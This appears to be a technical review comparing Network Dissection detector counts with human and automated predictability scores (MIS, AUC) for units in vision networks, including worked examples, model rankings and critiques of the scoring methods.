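For example, suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, so Δ(q⁺) = 0.35. For the weak query, the values are 0.30 and 0.40, so Δ(q⁻) = −0.10. The difference between the two is 0.45, of which 0.35 comes from the strong query and 0.10 from the weak one. Part of a unit's score can therefore come from the resemblance among its weakly activating images, just as a participant can find the answer by elimination.

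Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16 and multiply by it in their formula. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), has the same formula and value. They cannot have computed their reported scores this way. With cosine similarities, Δ lies between −2 and 2, so the difference in the brackets is at most 4. Multiplying by 0.16 gives at most 0.64, and σ(0.64) is about 0.65, yet they report groups of units with an average MIS of 0.99.

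The most likely explanation is that they divided by 0.16. A difference of about 0.74 would then be enough for a probability of 0.99. In the example above, division gives σ(0.45/0.16), or about 0.94, while multiplication gives 0.52. This step is worth checking before using the printed formula to reproduce the score.

Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one part of the score, the constant α, to human data. Using a random 5% of the units in IMI, they chose the value that roughly matched the range of the human scores. Because of α, the MIS is an average confidence, not strictly an accuracy. If the similarities point to the right answer in all twenty trials, but only narrowly, the MIS will be just above 0.5, whereas a participant who made the same choices would score 100%.

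### Checking the automated score against people

Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the human scores in IMI. The correlation was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit's human score is noisy because it comes from only about 30 responses. To estimate how much this noise limits the unit-level correlation, they simulated each response as a biased coin toss, with the unit's human score as the probability of a correct answer. In the simulation, the highest correlation that a measure could be expected to reach was about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the maximum.

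They also repeated the comparison with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS:

| Similarity measure | Correlation across models | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | About 0.5 |

All three measures correlate almost perfectly with human results when averaged over each model, even though LPIPS predicts human results poorly for single units. A correlation of 0.98 across models is therefore weak evidence that a measure works for individual units, because averaging removes most of the errors.

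The correlation across models may also partly reflect the choice of data points. There are 14 points for nine models because IMI includes results from several settings for two of them, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, which Zimmermann and colleagues also tested with harder queries. The human scores in the comparison range from about 0.6 to 0.9, whereas all nine models scored around 80% on the easy task with natural references. Much of the spread, and so perhaps much of the correlation, probably comes from task difficulty rather than differences between models.

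A stronger test is to predict human scores that nobody has measured yet. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for every unit of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that was not in IMI. From each model they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They ran the human experiment on these units with 236 new participants.

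People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on the randomly chosen units from IMI. These differences were significant, and the human averages were close to the predicted values. Across the new units, the correlation between MIS and human accuracy was 0.85. Selecting units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this figure does not mean that the MIS is more accurate than the earlier 0.80 suggested. The experiment does show that the MIS can find very easy and very hard units in advance, at least in these two networks.

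Like the human score, the MIS depends on the reference images, so Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a property of a unit together with a method of explaining it. The MIS still correlated at 0.95 with human scores across models when the references were feature visualizations and α was unchanged, so the method is not restricted to photographs.

Computing the MIS for all of a model's units takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that testing these units with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The human data cover only nine of the models. For the rest, the MIS relies on DreamSim matching human judgement, and DreamSim is built from vision networks. If such a network rates two images as similar because of a pattern that people don't notice, the MIS could rate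 a unit as predictable when people would find it hard to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that training networks to raise their MIS could produce models that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

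## Which models each measure ranks highest

Researchers have used both measures to compare whole models, and the rankings often conflict. Network Dissection finds the most concepts in very deep networks. GoogLeNet, a much smaller and less accurate network, has the highest average MIS of 835 models, and no model scored higher in the 2023 human study.

The table takes its detector counts from Bau and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Its human scores come from Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), and its MIS values come from Zimmermann and colleagues (2024). The supervision row uses human tests by Colin and colleagues instead.

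| Comparison | Detector counts | Predictability or other human tests | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and GoogLeNet | ResNet higher | GoogLeNet higher on the MIS and unbeaten in the human study | Opposite |
| DenseNet and GoogLeNet | DenseNet higher | GoogLeNet higher on the MIS and unbeaten in the human study | Opposite |
| ResNet and DenseNet | ResNet higher | ResNet apparently higher on the MIS | Same |
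| More and less accurate models | More object concepts in more accurate models | Lower MIS in more accurate models, no trend in human accuracy | Opposite |
| Early and late training | Object detectors appear after about one pass through the data | MIS peaks after one pass, then falls | Opposite |
| Early and late layers | More object and scene detectors in late layers | MIS rises with depth through most of the network | Mostly the same |
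| Supervised and self-supervised training | More object detectors with supervision | People understand supervised features better | Same |
| Batch normalization | Fewer detectors in a network trained with it | Lower MIS in normalization layers than in convolutional ones | Same, but for different comparisons |

### Architecture

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of four architectures. ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which came second. The top three networks were ResNet-152, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, whose names include their approximate number of layers. Both studies therefore concluded that depth seems to help. Dividing the number of concepts by the number of units in the layer puts VGG first.

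In the 2023 human study, the newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. When the references were synthetic, GoogLeNet kept its rank, and the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples significantly outperformed every other model except GoogLeNet.

The design may have favoured GoogLeNet because its units came only from the last layers of each module. Researchers had also developed feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet. This could have helped GoogLeNet in the synthetic condition, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each model.

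The MIS results make the choice of layers a less likely explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues scored every layer of each model except the first and last, and GoogLeNet still had the highest average of the 835 models, at 0.908. The lowest was about 0.80. The models it outscored include versions of ResNet-152, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, the three networks that Network Dissection ranks above it.

The two measures rank architectures differently mainly because of GoogLeNet, which is fourth of five by detector count but first by MIS. AlexNet has the lowest detector count, but it is missing from both the human study and the 835 models, so its position on the other measure is unknown. ResNet seems to rank above DenseNet on both measures, with ResNet-50 above DenseNet-201 by MIS. When the query images are less extreme, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 appear to swap places, but GoogLeNet remains the highest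 of the nine models from the human study.

### Task performance

Bau and colleagues also tested whether networks with more object detectors have more useful features. They ran photographs from action40, an action-recognition dataset, through each network and trained a linear classifier to recognise the action using only the activations in the last convolutional layer. Networks with detectors for more object concepts tended to give higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency on three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects.

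However, the networks form two clusters. Supervised networks, which learned from labelled images, have more object detectors and higher accuracy than self-supervised networks, which learned from tasks that need no labels. Two such clusters produce a positive correlation even if detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each one. The best features for action40 came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, even though it detects fewer object concepts than the one trained on Places. The evidence for a link among supervised networks alone is therefore weaker than the overall correlation suggests.

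By contrast, the average MIS falls as ImageNet accuracy rises across the 835 models. The figure in the 2024 paper gives a correlation of −0.54, or −0.59 when computed on ranks, while the text gives −0.5 and −0.55. A correlation of −0.54 means accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in average MIS, so models with similar accuracy can still differ considerably on it.

Zimmermann and colleagues also list the models with the best combinations of the two, meaning that no other model is better on both accuracy and MIS. These are five of them:

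| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| A ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| A ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Replacing GoogLeNet with this ResNet-50 raises accuracy by 12 points and lowers MIS by only 0.007. Going from there to CAFormer-B36 raises accuracy by another seven points but lowers MIS by 0.037. The drop in MIS therefore becomes noticeable only among the most accurate models.

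The same list gives a pruned ResNet-101 variant an MIS of 0.985, almost certainly a misprint for 0.895. The variant is more accurate than GoogLeNet, so a score of 0.985 would put it ahead on both accuracy and MIS, and GoogLeNet would not be on the list.

Human scores show a weaker pattern. The nine models in the 2023 study range from about 60% to 85% in ImageNet accuracy. People's prediction accuracy did not depend on a model's ImageNet accuracy when they were given natural references, but it declined as ImageNet accuracy rose when the references were synthetic. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that models whose decisions more closely resemble people's were no easier to predict.

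The opposite correlations may both hold, because they involve different models and different kinds of accuracy. Bau and colleagues measured how well a network's features transfer to a new task, and included networks trained without labels. The MIS study used accuracy on ImageNet, and all of its models had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Training on labels could increase both the number of object detectors and transfer accuracy, even though the more accurate models among those trained on labels have a lower MIS.

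### Training time

Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to snapshots of an AlexNet taken while it learned to classify scenes from Places205. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in its last convolutional layer after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, or just over one pass through the dataset. Normal training lasts 300,000 iterations, about 32 passes. An AlexNet trained on Places ends up with detectors for 40 object concepts, so the count must rise a good deal after the first ones appear.

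Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measured the average MIS of its units after each one. The average was above 0.5 even before training, when the units seemed to respond largely to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while classification accuracy improved. The early rise came mainly from the later layers, and the earliest layers did not improve.

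A ResNet-50 reaches its highest MIS after one epoch on ImageNet, or about 1.3 million images. Object detectors first appear in AlexNet after it has seen more images than that. The comparison is rough because the networks and datasets differ, but the two measures clearly favour different stages of training. A network trained only until its MIS peaks may have hardly any object detectors.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features that people easily recognise, such as colours and basic shapes, because these already help a little with classification. Blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. They suggest that the network later replaces the simple features with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Some of the units whose MIS fell most fit this account. The images that activate them most strongly share an obvious visual feature after the first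 epoch and a less obvious one after the last.

Network Dissection does not directly support such a replacement. Bau and colleagues looked for units that changed from one category of concept to another during training, and found no sign that units in the last convolutional layer detect textures or materials before they detect objects or parts. Some units did change from one object to another. Zhou and colleagues describe two that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. Another unit was already detecting snowy mountains at iteration 2,446.

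But Network Dissection could easily miss an early stage in which units respond to colour. Colours cover so much of Broden that even a unit active only on one colour of average coverage would score only slightly above the 0.04 cut-off. If a little over a quarter of its active area were on other colours, it would not count as a detector. Early in training, a unit's activations could therefore be easy to predict from colour even though the unit has no label.

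The number of detectors does not always increase with training, either. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on either ImageNet or Places, then continued training it on the other dataset. The number of object concepts first fell and then kept rising when the network moved from ImageNet to Places, but slowly fell when it moved from Places to ImageNet. In both cases, just over half of the layer's 256 units kept their concept. The count depends on what the network is learning to recognise as well as how long it has trained, and it can fall as a network adapts to ImageNet, just as the ResNet-50's MIS fell.

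### Supervision

Supervised networks score higher on both measures, at least for objects. Bau and colleagues compared supervised AlexNets with networks of the same or a similar architecture trained on self-supervised tasks, such as solving image puzzles, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, or adding colour to grey images. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Supervised training on Places365 produced the most distinct concepts.

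The specific task also mattered. The colouring network, which saw only greyscale images, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some object detectors, perhaps because recognising the people and cars that make sounds helps with its task. Bau and colleagues concluded that units tend to represent the concepts a network needs for its task.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a comparison of vision transformers, reports a similar result. It tests whether the sign of a single unit's value, positive or negative, can distinguish images of one broad category from the rest. For each category, it counts the units with an area under the ROC curve above 0.70. A supervised ViT-Base had more such units than the self-supervised DINOv2 in all ten categories listed, including 107 versus 30 for primates and 8 versus 1 for birds.

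This test somewhat favours the supervised model, which had learned to tell apart the ImageNet classes that make up the categories. DINOv2 had the best unit for primates and for furniture, so supervision seems to increase the number of units that match a category more than it improves the best match.

Colin and colleagues found that people could locate and describe the features of a supervised transformer better than those of four foundation models of the same size. The tests were not forced-choice, and two of the four foundation models had learned from captions as well as images. The MIS ranking cannot show how supervised models compare with models that had no supervised training, because all 835 models in it had some supervised training on ImageNet.

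Learning from captions has no consistent effect on the MIS. Of the nine models in the human study, the ResNet-50 trained with CLIP appears to rank second on the MIS, just behind GoogLeNet, while the vision transformer trained with CLIP ranks last. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to produce captions and found many object detectors in it, but did not test caption training on other architectures.

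### Depth within a network

The measures also partly agree about which layers of a network are easiest to interpret, since both tend to improve through the middle. Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in later layers in every architecture they examined. The average MIS starts high, decreases over the first fifth of a network's depth, then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth, close to where Network Dissection usually makes its comparisons.

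In the human study, a layer's position made little difference to how predictable its units were, except in the two models trained with CLIP, where units in later layers were clearly easier to predict.

### Batch normalization

Networks trained with batch normalization seem to score worse on both measures. In the experiment by Bau and colleagues, an AlexNet trained with it had significantly fewer detectors than one trained without it. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain this, since three networks trained from different random starting weights had similar counts. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

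The MIS result is a comparison of layers, not of networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in batch-normalization layers have a slightly lower average MIS than units in convolutional layers. This does not show that batch normalization makes a network harder to predict. Once training is over, the layer only rescales and shifts each channel:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where x is the channel's value before the layer, y is the value after it, and μ, σ, γ and β are constants for that channel. If γ is positive, the mean over all positions puts images in the same order before and after the layer. If γ is negative, the order reverses, so the strong and weak images swap roles, but the formula for the MIS gives the same result.

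A convolutional channel and its normalized version should therefore have almost the same MIS, if both values come from before the next nonlinear step. The average difference probably comes from how some architectures use normalization. DenseNet, for instance, normalizes the combined output of many earlier layers before each convolution. Consistent with this, the two kinds of layer in the ResNet-50 showed no general difference in how their MIS changed during training.

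To test whether batch normalization lowers predictability, researchers would need to score networks trained with and without it, as Bau and colleagues did for detectors. For now, the two measures seem to agree about batch normalization mostly because the findings happen to be worded similarly.

### No direct comparison

There appears to be no published study that applies both measures to the same units. The reversals above are inferences from separate studies.

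Two studies come fairly close to comparing the two measures. Bau and colleagues had people check the labels of individual units, but only asked whether a label described the image patches that activated the unit most strongly. Gale and colleagues compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one kind of object. They noted that researchers had drawn similar conclusions from statistical selectivity and from whether people could interpret images generated for a unit, without knowing whether these two measures agree. But asking people to interpret generated images doesn't test whether they can predict how a unit will respond to new photographs.

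The separate studies differ in several ways that could affect the ranking:

- **Versions of each architecture.** Network Dissection's results are for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, while the human study used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201. This matters less for the MIS, which covers all four.
- **Layers.** The detector counts for different architectures come from the last convolutional layer. The human study sampled many layers, and the MIS averages over nearly all of them. GoogLeNet could lead on average without leading in its last layer.
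- **Training data.** Many of the networks in the detector comparisons learned from Places, which gives higher counts than ImageNet. The models in the MIS study all trained on ImageNet, so nobody knows whether Places also makes units easier to predict.
- **Test images.** Network Dissection looks for a unit's strongest activations in Broden, and the other studies look for them in ImageNet. A unit that responds to an object common in only one of these datasets could look quite different in the two tests.

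The difference in layers is probably the most serious one for the architecture result. MIS drops in the final tenth of a typical network, so ranking these architectures by their last convolutional layers alone could give a different order from ranking them by overall average. Nobody has published a ranking by those layers alone.

Running Network Dissection on the GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 units that people have already been tested on would directly test whether units with a higher IoU are also easier to predict, with the architecture, layer and training data held constant. This would take fairly little work, because the human responses for 767 units are public and Network Dissection only requires running the networks on Broden.

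## Overlap with a label versus telling strong from weak activations

Differences in layers, training data and test images may explain some of the conflict between the two rankings. But the two measures can rank two units in opposite orders even on the same images, because they penalise different mistakes. A unit gets a low IoU if the concept is much broader than the set of images that activate the unit strongly, but a person who uses that concept to tell a strongly activating image from a weakly activating one will still usually be right.

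### A common notation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the scoring methods of 19 studies into one notation. For a set of images, the vector a lists the unit's activation on each image, and the vector c lists how much each image shows a concept. An entry of c can be a dataset label (1 or 0) or the fraction of raters who see the concept in that image. A score measures how well the two vectors agree.

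Many scores first turn both vectors into ones and zeros. B(a) is 1 for a fixed top fraction of the activations and 0 for the rest, and B(c) is 1 where c is at least 0.5. In this notation,

IoU = B(a)·B(c) / (‖B(a)‖₁ + ‖B(c)‖₁ − B(a)·B(c))

where the dot product counts the images that activate the unit strongly and also show the concept, and ‖·‖₁ counts the ones in a vector. In Network Dissection, each entry stands for a pixel instead of an image.

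An evaluation of this kind requires choosing a score, a source for c, the size of the piece each entry represents, and a dataset. Network Dissection and the 2023 human study by Zimmermann and colleagues differ on all four. Network Dissection uses IoU as its score, while Oikarinen, Yan and Weng classify the human study's score as approximately the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

### AUC and the forced choice

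To compute the AUC, take every pair that consists of one strongly activating image j and one other image i. With P strongly activating images and N others,

AUC = (1/PN) Σⱼ Σᵢ h(cⱼ, cᵢ)

where h is 1 if cⱼ is larger than cᵢ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if cⱼ is smaller. The AUC is therefore the chance that a random strongly activating image matches the concept better than a random weakly activating one, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the same interpretation for medical tests, as the chance that a random diseased patient looks more suspicious than a random healthy one.

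A forced-choice trial is one such comparison. Suppose a participant judges how well each query image matches the strong references, picks the better match, and guesses if the two seem equal. Over many trials, their accuracy will approach the AUC of their judgement as a predictor of strong activation. *Criterion-free parameter-free distribution-independent index of diagnostic test performance* (Massof and Emmel, 1987) states this equivalence for two-alternative forced choices in general. *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, an experiment on visual attention, points out that the equivalence depends on some assumptions. For the image task, the judgement of one query must not depend on the other query, and the queries must be drawn at random from the strong and weak groups.

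The automated versions have the same form. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, the score is the percentage of trials in which the similarity model selects the correct query. The MIS replaces the jump from 0 to 1 in h with the sigmoid function, which also gives ½ for a tie.

### Two units in opposite orders

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, and units A and B are each strongly active on 10 of them. Unit A's concept appears in 10 images, and the unit is strongly active on six of those. Unit B's concept appears in 100 images, including all 10 on which the unit is strongly active.

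For unit A, the union is 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 images, so the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. For unit B, it is 10 + 100 − 10 = 100 images, so the IoU is 10/100, or 0.10.

The AUC requires comparing each of the 10 strong images with each of the 990 others, which makes 9,900 pairs:

| Pairs | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong image shows the concept (counts 1) | 6 × 986 = 5,916 | 10 × 900 = 9,000 |
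| Both or neither show it (counts ½) | 6 × 4 + 4 × 986 = 3,968 | 10 × 90 = 900 |
| Only the weak image shows it (counts 0) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0 |
| AUC | (5,916 + 1,984)/9,900 = 0.80 | (9,000 + 450)/9,900 = 0.95 |

Unit A is ahead on IoU and unit B is ahead on AUC. With labels that are only 1 or 0, the reason is visible in a shorter formula:

AUC = ½(1 + p − q)

Here p is the concept share, the fraction of strong images that show the concept, and q is the fraction of the other images that show it. Unit B's concept appears in 90 images that don't activate the unit strongly. There are nine times as many of these as strong images, so the IoU is very low, but they make up only 9% of the 990 other images, so they lower the AUC by less than 0.05. Unit A's AUC falls far more because four of its ten strong images lack the concept, and a participant has to guess in most trials that use those four.

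Unit B would keep the higher AUC until its concept became broad enough to appear on 410 of the 1,000 images. The unit's IoU would then be 0.024, too low for Network Dissection to count it as a detector.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn about this effect in datasets where positive cases are rare. People see a high specificity, which is the fraction of negative cases that a test correctly rejects, and draw the wrong conclusion about the test's reliability. Unit B has a specificity of 91%, but someone who expected strong activation whenever they saw the concept would be wrong 90 times out of 100.

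The order also depends on which vector is the predictor. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call the version that predicts the concept from the activation "inverse AUC". If activations are only strong or weak, unit A's inverse AUC is still 0.80, but unit B's is 0.55, because unit B is weakly active on 90% of the images that show its concept. Researchers often report this version as AUC. For example, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a paper on a method for labelling units, reports how well a unit's activation separates random images from those generated using the unit's label. A high AUC of this kind means something different from a high score in the human task.

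### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng propose two tests for deciding which scores to trust. Both take a concept that describes a unit well and corrupt the concept's labels, which should lower the score.

The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability ½, which is like describing a unit that responds to all cats as responding only to black cats. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until about twice as many have it, which is like describing a unit that responds only to dogs as responding to animals.

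The result for each score is the percentage of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1. The real units came from eight settings, including image classifiers, bird-attribute detectors and two language models. The simulated ideal units were active on exactly the images that show their concept. The concept's frequency ranged from about half of the images to one in 10,000. A score passed if the percentage was above 90% on both tests, for real and simulated units alike.

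| Score | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | Pass |
| AUC | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 60% | 99.99% | 100% | Fail |
| Concept share | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Fail |
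| Coverage | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | Fail |

Correlation here means the Pearson correlation between a and c. It ranks units A and B in the same order as IoU does. With activations reduced to strong and weak, the correlation is 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B.

The concept share, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call recall, never falls when a label is applied to more images. If all of a unit's top images show dogs, they all show animals too, so "animal" scores as high as "dog". The human check of Network Dissection's labels therefore could not detect labels that were too broad, and most similar checks can't either.

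AUC fails only when the concept is rare. For an ideal unit whose concept appears on a fraction γ of the images, doubling the labels lowers the AUC by γ/(2(1 − γ)). This drop is 0.056 when γ is 10%, 0.005 at 1%, and 0.0005 at 0.1%. It was below 0.001 at the two lowest of the simulation's five frequencies, which explains the 60% result. The IoU falls from 1 to about ½ at every frequency.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng report AUC drops about one and a half times as large as this formula gives. Their balanced accuracy results do match the formula, and the two scores should be identical when labels are 1 or 0. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, since the reported AUC drops also shrink towards zero as the concept becomes rarer.

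The results for real units fit this explanation. More scores passed on the bird dataset, where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, than on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of images. The strongly activating images in the human study are rarer still, at about 0.02% of the dataset for each unit.

Adding random labels is an artificial way to broaden a concept, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested real broader concepts on the output units of a vision transformer. They replaced each ImageNet class with the smallest category that contains it in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The AUC fell for 52% of the units, compared with 17% when the extra labels were random, perhaps because some of the real categories more than doubled the number of labelled images. This is still far short of passing the test, whereas the IoU fell for 99.8% of the units.

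IoU passes this test less clearly than the averages suggest. In one of the eight settings, the output layer of a network trained on Places365, only 57% of units had a lower IoU after half the labels were removed. IoU always falls in this test if there is any overlap, but it may fall very little when a unit is active on only a small part of its concept. For a Network Dissection unit that is active only on one average colour, removing half of the colour's labels at random lowers the IoU from 0.055 to 0.052.

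Two of the settings also favour IoU. Nobody knows the correct concept for units in hidden layers, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used the label with the highest IoU. Damaging a label chosen this way is especially likely to lower its IoU.

### What a pass supports

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. They also checked whether each score ranked correct pairings of unit and concept above incorrect ones, using units with known concepts, mostly output units that each stand for one class. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, AUC 0.77 and the concept share 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. IoU may trail correlation because it ignores all differences among strong activations and among weak ones. Units in hidden layers could behave differently.

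These results support using IoU to decide which of several concepts best describes a unit. A detector count also requires applying a cut-off and counting the distinct labels in a layer, and neither test examines those steps. Units A and B both exceed 0.04, so each would add one detector to the count, although one has an IoU more than four times as high. A layer of units like B would get the same count as a layer of units like A if both had the same number of distinct labels. So IoU can be a sound way to score an explanation even when the detector count based on it summarizes a model poorly.

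The best available label can also be a poor one. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used an image-and-text model to estimate how well labels from different methods correlate with activations over the whole ImageNet validation set. For units near the end of a ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection had an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the best method that gives each unit a single concept. They think Network Dissection scored low mainly because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, and that it might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on places.

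A label may also fit the images used to choose it better than it fits new ones. Network Dissection picks the best of more than a thousand labels and reports its IoU on the same images, whereas Oikarinen, Yan and Weng recommend using separate images for choosing a label and scoring it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes labelling a unit as the inverse of learning and derives limits on how much a score can change between the test images and new ones. It calls the framework with the two tests a good starting point that still lacks rigorous theory.

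Human studies have relied on weaker scores partly because of cost. People need to rate only the top images to estimate the concept share, but IoU and correlation depend on where the concept appears in the entire dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that a full correlation estimate for one unit and one label would cost about $600, with three raters per image. Rating errors are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The crowd workers in their study were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, that error rate produces about 129 false positives and nine true positives.

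They reduced the cost to $0.72 by showing raters mainly the images expected to affect the correlation most, then correcting for the uneven sampling and likely errors. With 90 images per unit, they expected the estimate to be off by 12% to 16%. Across 200 units, the best of five labelling methods had an average correlation of 0.19. So even when people judge labels with a score that passes both tests, one concept usually accounts for little of a unit's behaviour across all images.

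### Where the match with AUC is loose

Participants in the human task never see a named concept, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat the group of strong references as the concept. Each entry of c is then an image's resemblance to that group. The formula still works, but the concept now comes from the unit's own activations and changes from trial to trial with the references. Because the human task in its present form has no fixed set of labels to halve or double, the two tests cannot be run on it.

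The weakness that the extra-labels test reveals can still affect the task. In the earlier example of bedrooms with lamps, if few of the weakly activating images show bedrooms, a participant who thinks the unit responds to bedrooms will score almost as well as one who has noticed the lamps. Participants may also answer by elimination, which a single resemblance value per image does not capture.

The other difference is which images are compared with the strong ones. AUC uses all the others, whereas the easiest version of the human task uses only the images that activate the unit least. Suppose the 90 extra images that show unit B's concept activate the unit moderately. They would never appear as weak queries, so unit B's score would rise from 95% to 100% for a participant who knew the concept. Unit A's would stay at 80% if none of its weak queries showed the concept. But if unit B's 90 extra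 images were the ones that activated it least, both queries would show the concept in every trial, and the same participant would do no better than chance.

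## Strongest activations versus the rest of the range

A unit takes a value at every position in every image, and most of those values are neither very high nor very low. Network Dissection sorts them into two groups, the top 0.5% and everything else. The usual human task leaves out most images. Both scores can therefore depend heavily on a small part of a unit's activation range.

### A ceiling for common concepts

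Network Dissection treats a value just below the threshold the same as the unit's lowest value. Pixels below the threshold still affect the score, because each one labelled with the concept counts as a miss. For a common concept, these misses can make it impossible for any unit to qualify as a detector.

Suppose a concept covers 20% of the pixels and a unit tracks it perfectly, meaning that the unit's activation is higher on every pixel of the concept than on any other pixel. Only the highest 0.5% of values pass the threshold, so even this unit can only reach the general limit on IoU, the smaller area divided by the larger:

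IoU = 0.005/0.20 = 0.025

The unit's IoU is below the cut-off of 0.04, so it does not count as a detector. The same calculation rules out every concept that covers more than 0.005/0.04, or 12.5%, of the pixels. If the threshold included the top 20% of values instead, this unit would have an IoU of 1.

People might still find the unit easy to predict. If the concept were sky, the strong references would mostly be photographs filled with sky and the weak ones would have none. A participant would probably notice this quickly and choose the query image with more sky.

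The calculation assumes that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the images scored for that concept. Bau and colleagues set the threshold over the whole of Broden, but they score a concept only on images with a label from the same category. For colours the assumption holds almost exactly, since every image has colour labels. Other categories cover fewer images, and a unit may be more or less active on them than on the rest of Broden. Suppose the images with material labels made up a quarter of Broden's pixels and contained all of a unit's active area. The unit would then be active on 2% of the pixels in those images, and its ceiling for a material covering 20% of those pixels would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.10. If the unit were mostly active on other images, the ceiling would be below 0.025.

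### Harder versions of the human task

Like detector counts, human prediction accuracy in its standard form ignores most of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues took their references and queries from the 200 images at each end of the range, out of about 1.28 million, so about 99.97% of the images were not used. The images they used are a smaller share of the data than Network Dissection's 0.5%, although that figure counts positions rather than images. Unlike detector counts, the task does include the weak end of the range.

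Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of their nine models, ResNet-50 and the ResNet-50 trained with CLIP. They kept the same extreme references but chose less extreme queries at both ends of the range. The table shows where the strong queries came from.

| Difficulty | Source of the strong queries | Images that activate the unit more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (the standard task) | Just below the references | About 180 |
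| Medium | 99th percentile | About 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | About 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 192,000 |

With natural references, accuracy dropped sharply between the easy and medium levels and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the medium level. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic references at the hard level, because accuracy with them was fairly low even at the easy level.

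They describe the step from easy to medium as small, and the medium queries are still near the top 1%, but about 70 times as many images rank above a medium query as above an easy one. A participant may have learned what the 180 images that activate the unit most strongly have in common without learning anything that applies to the next 12,000.

Almost every unit became harder to predict as the task became more difficult. The drop in accuracy was not strongly related to a unit's accuracy on the easy, standard task, so units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not necessarily stay easy. A high score on the standard task is therefore weak evidence that people can predict the unit's more ordinary activations.

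Because of a mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level, but accuracy fell just as quickly when Zimmermann and colleagues analyzed those 63 alone. A more important limit is that the experiment included only two models, too few to show whether a harder task would change the ranking of all nine models.

### Whether the harder task is fair

One could object that the harder task tests participants on something the references never showed them. A unit might respond most strongly to one kind of image and less strongly to another, so its activation distribution could have a small separate peak at the top. The references would then all come from that peak and the harder queries from outside it, and even a participant who understood the references perfectly might have no basis for choosing.

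Zimmermann and colleagues checked for such additional peaks and found none. Each distribution they plotted had a single peak and tapered off smoothly towards the ends, so they expect the harder queries to reflect the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

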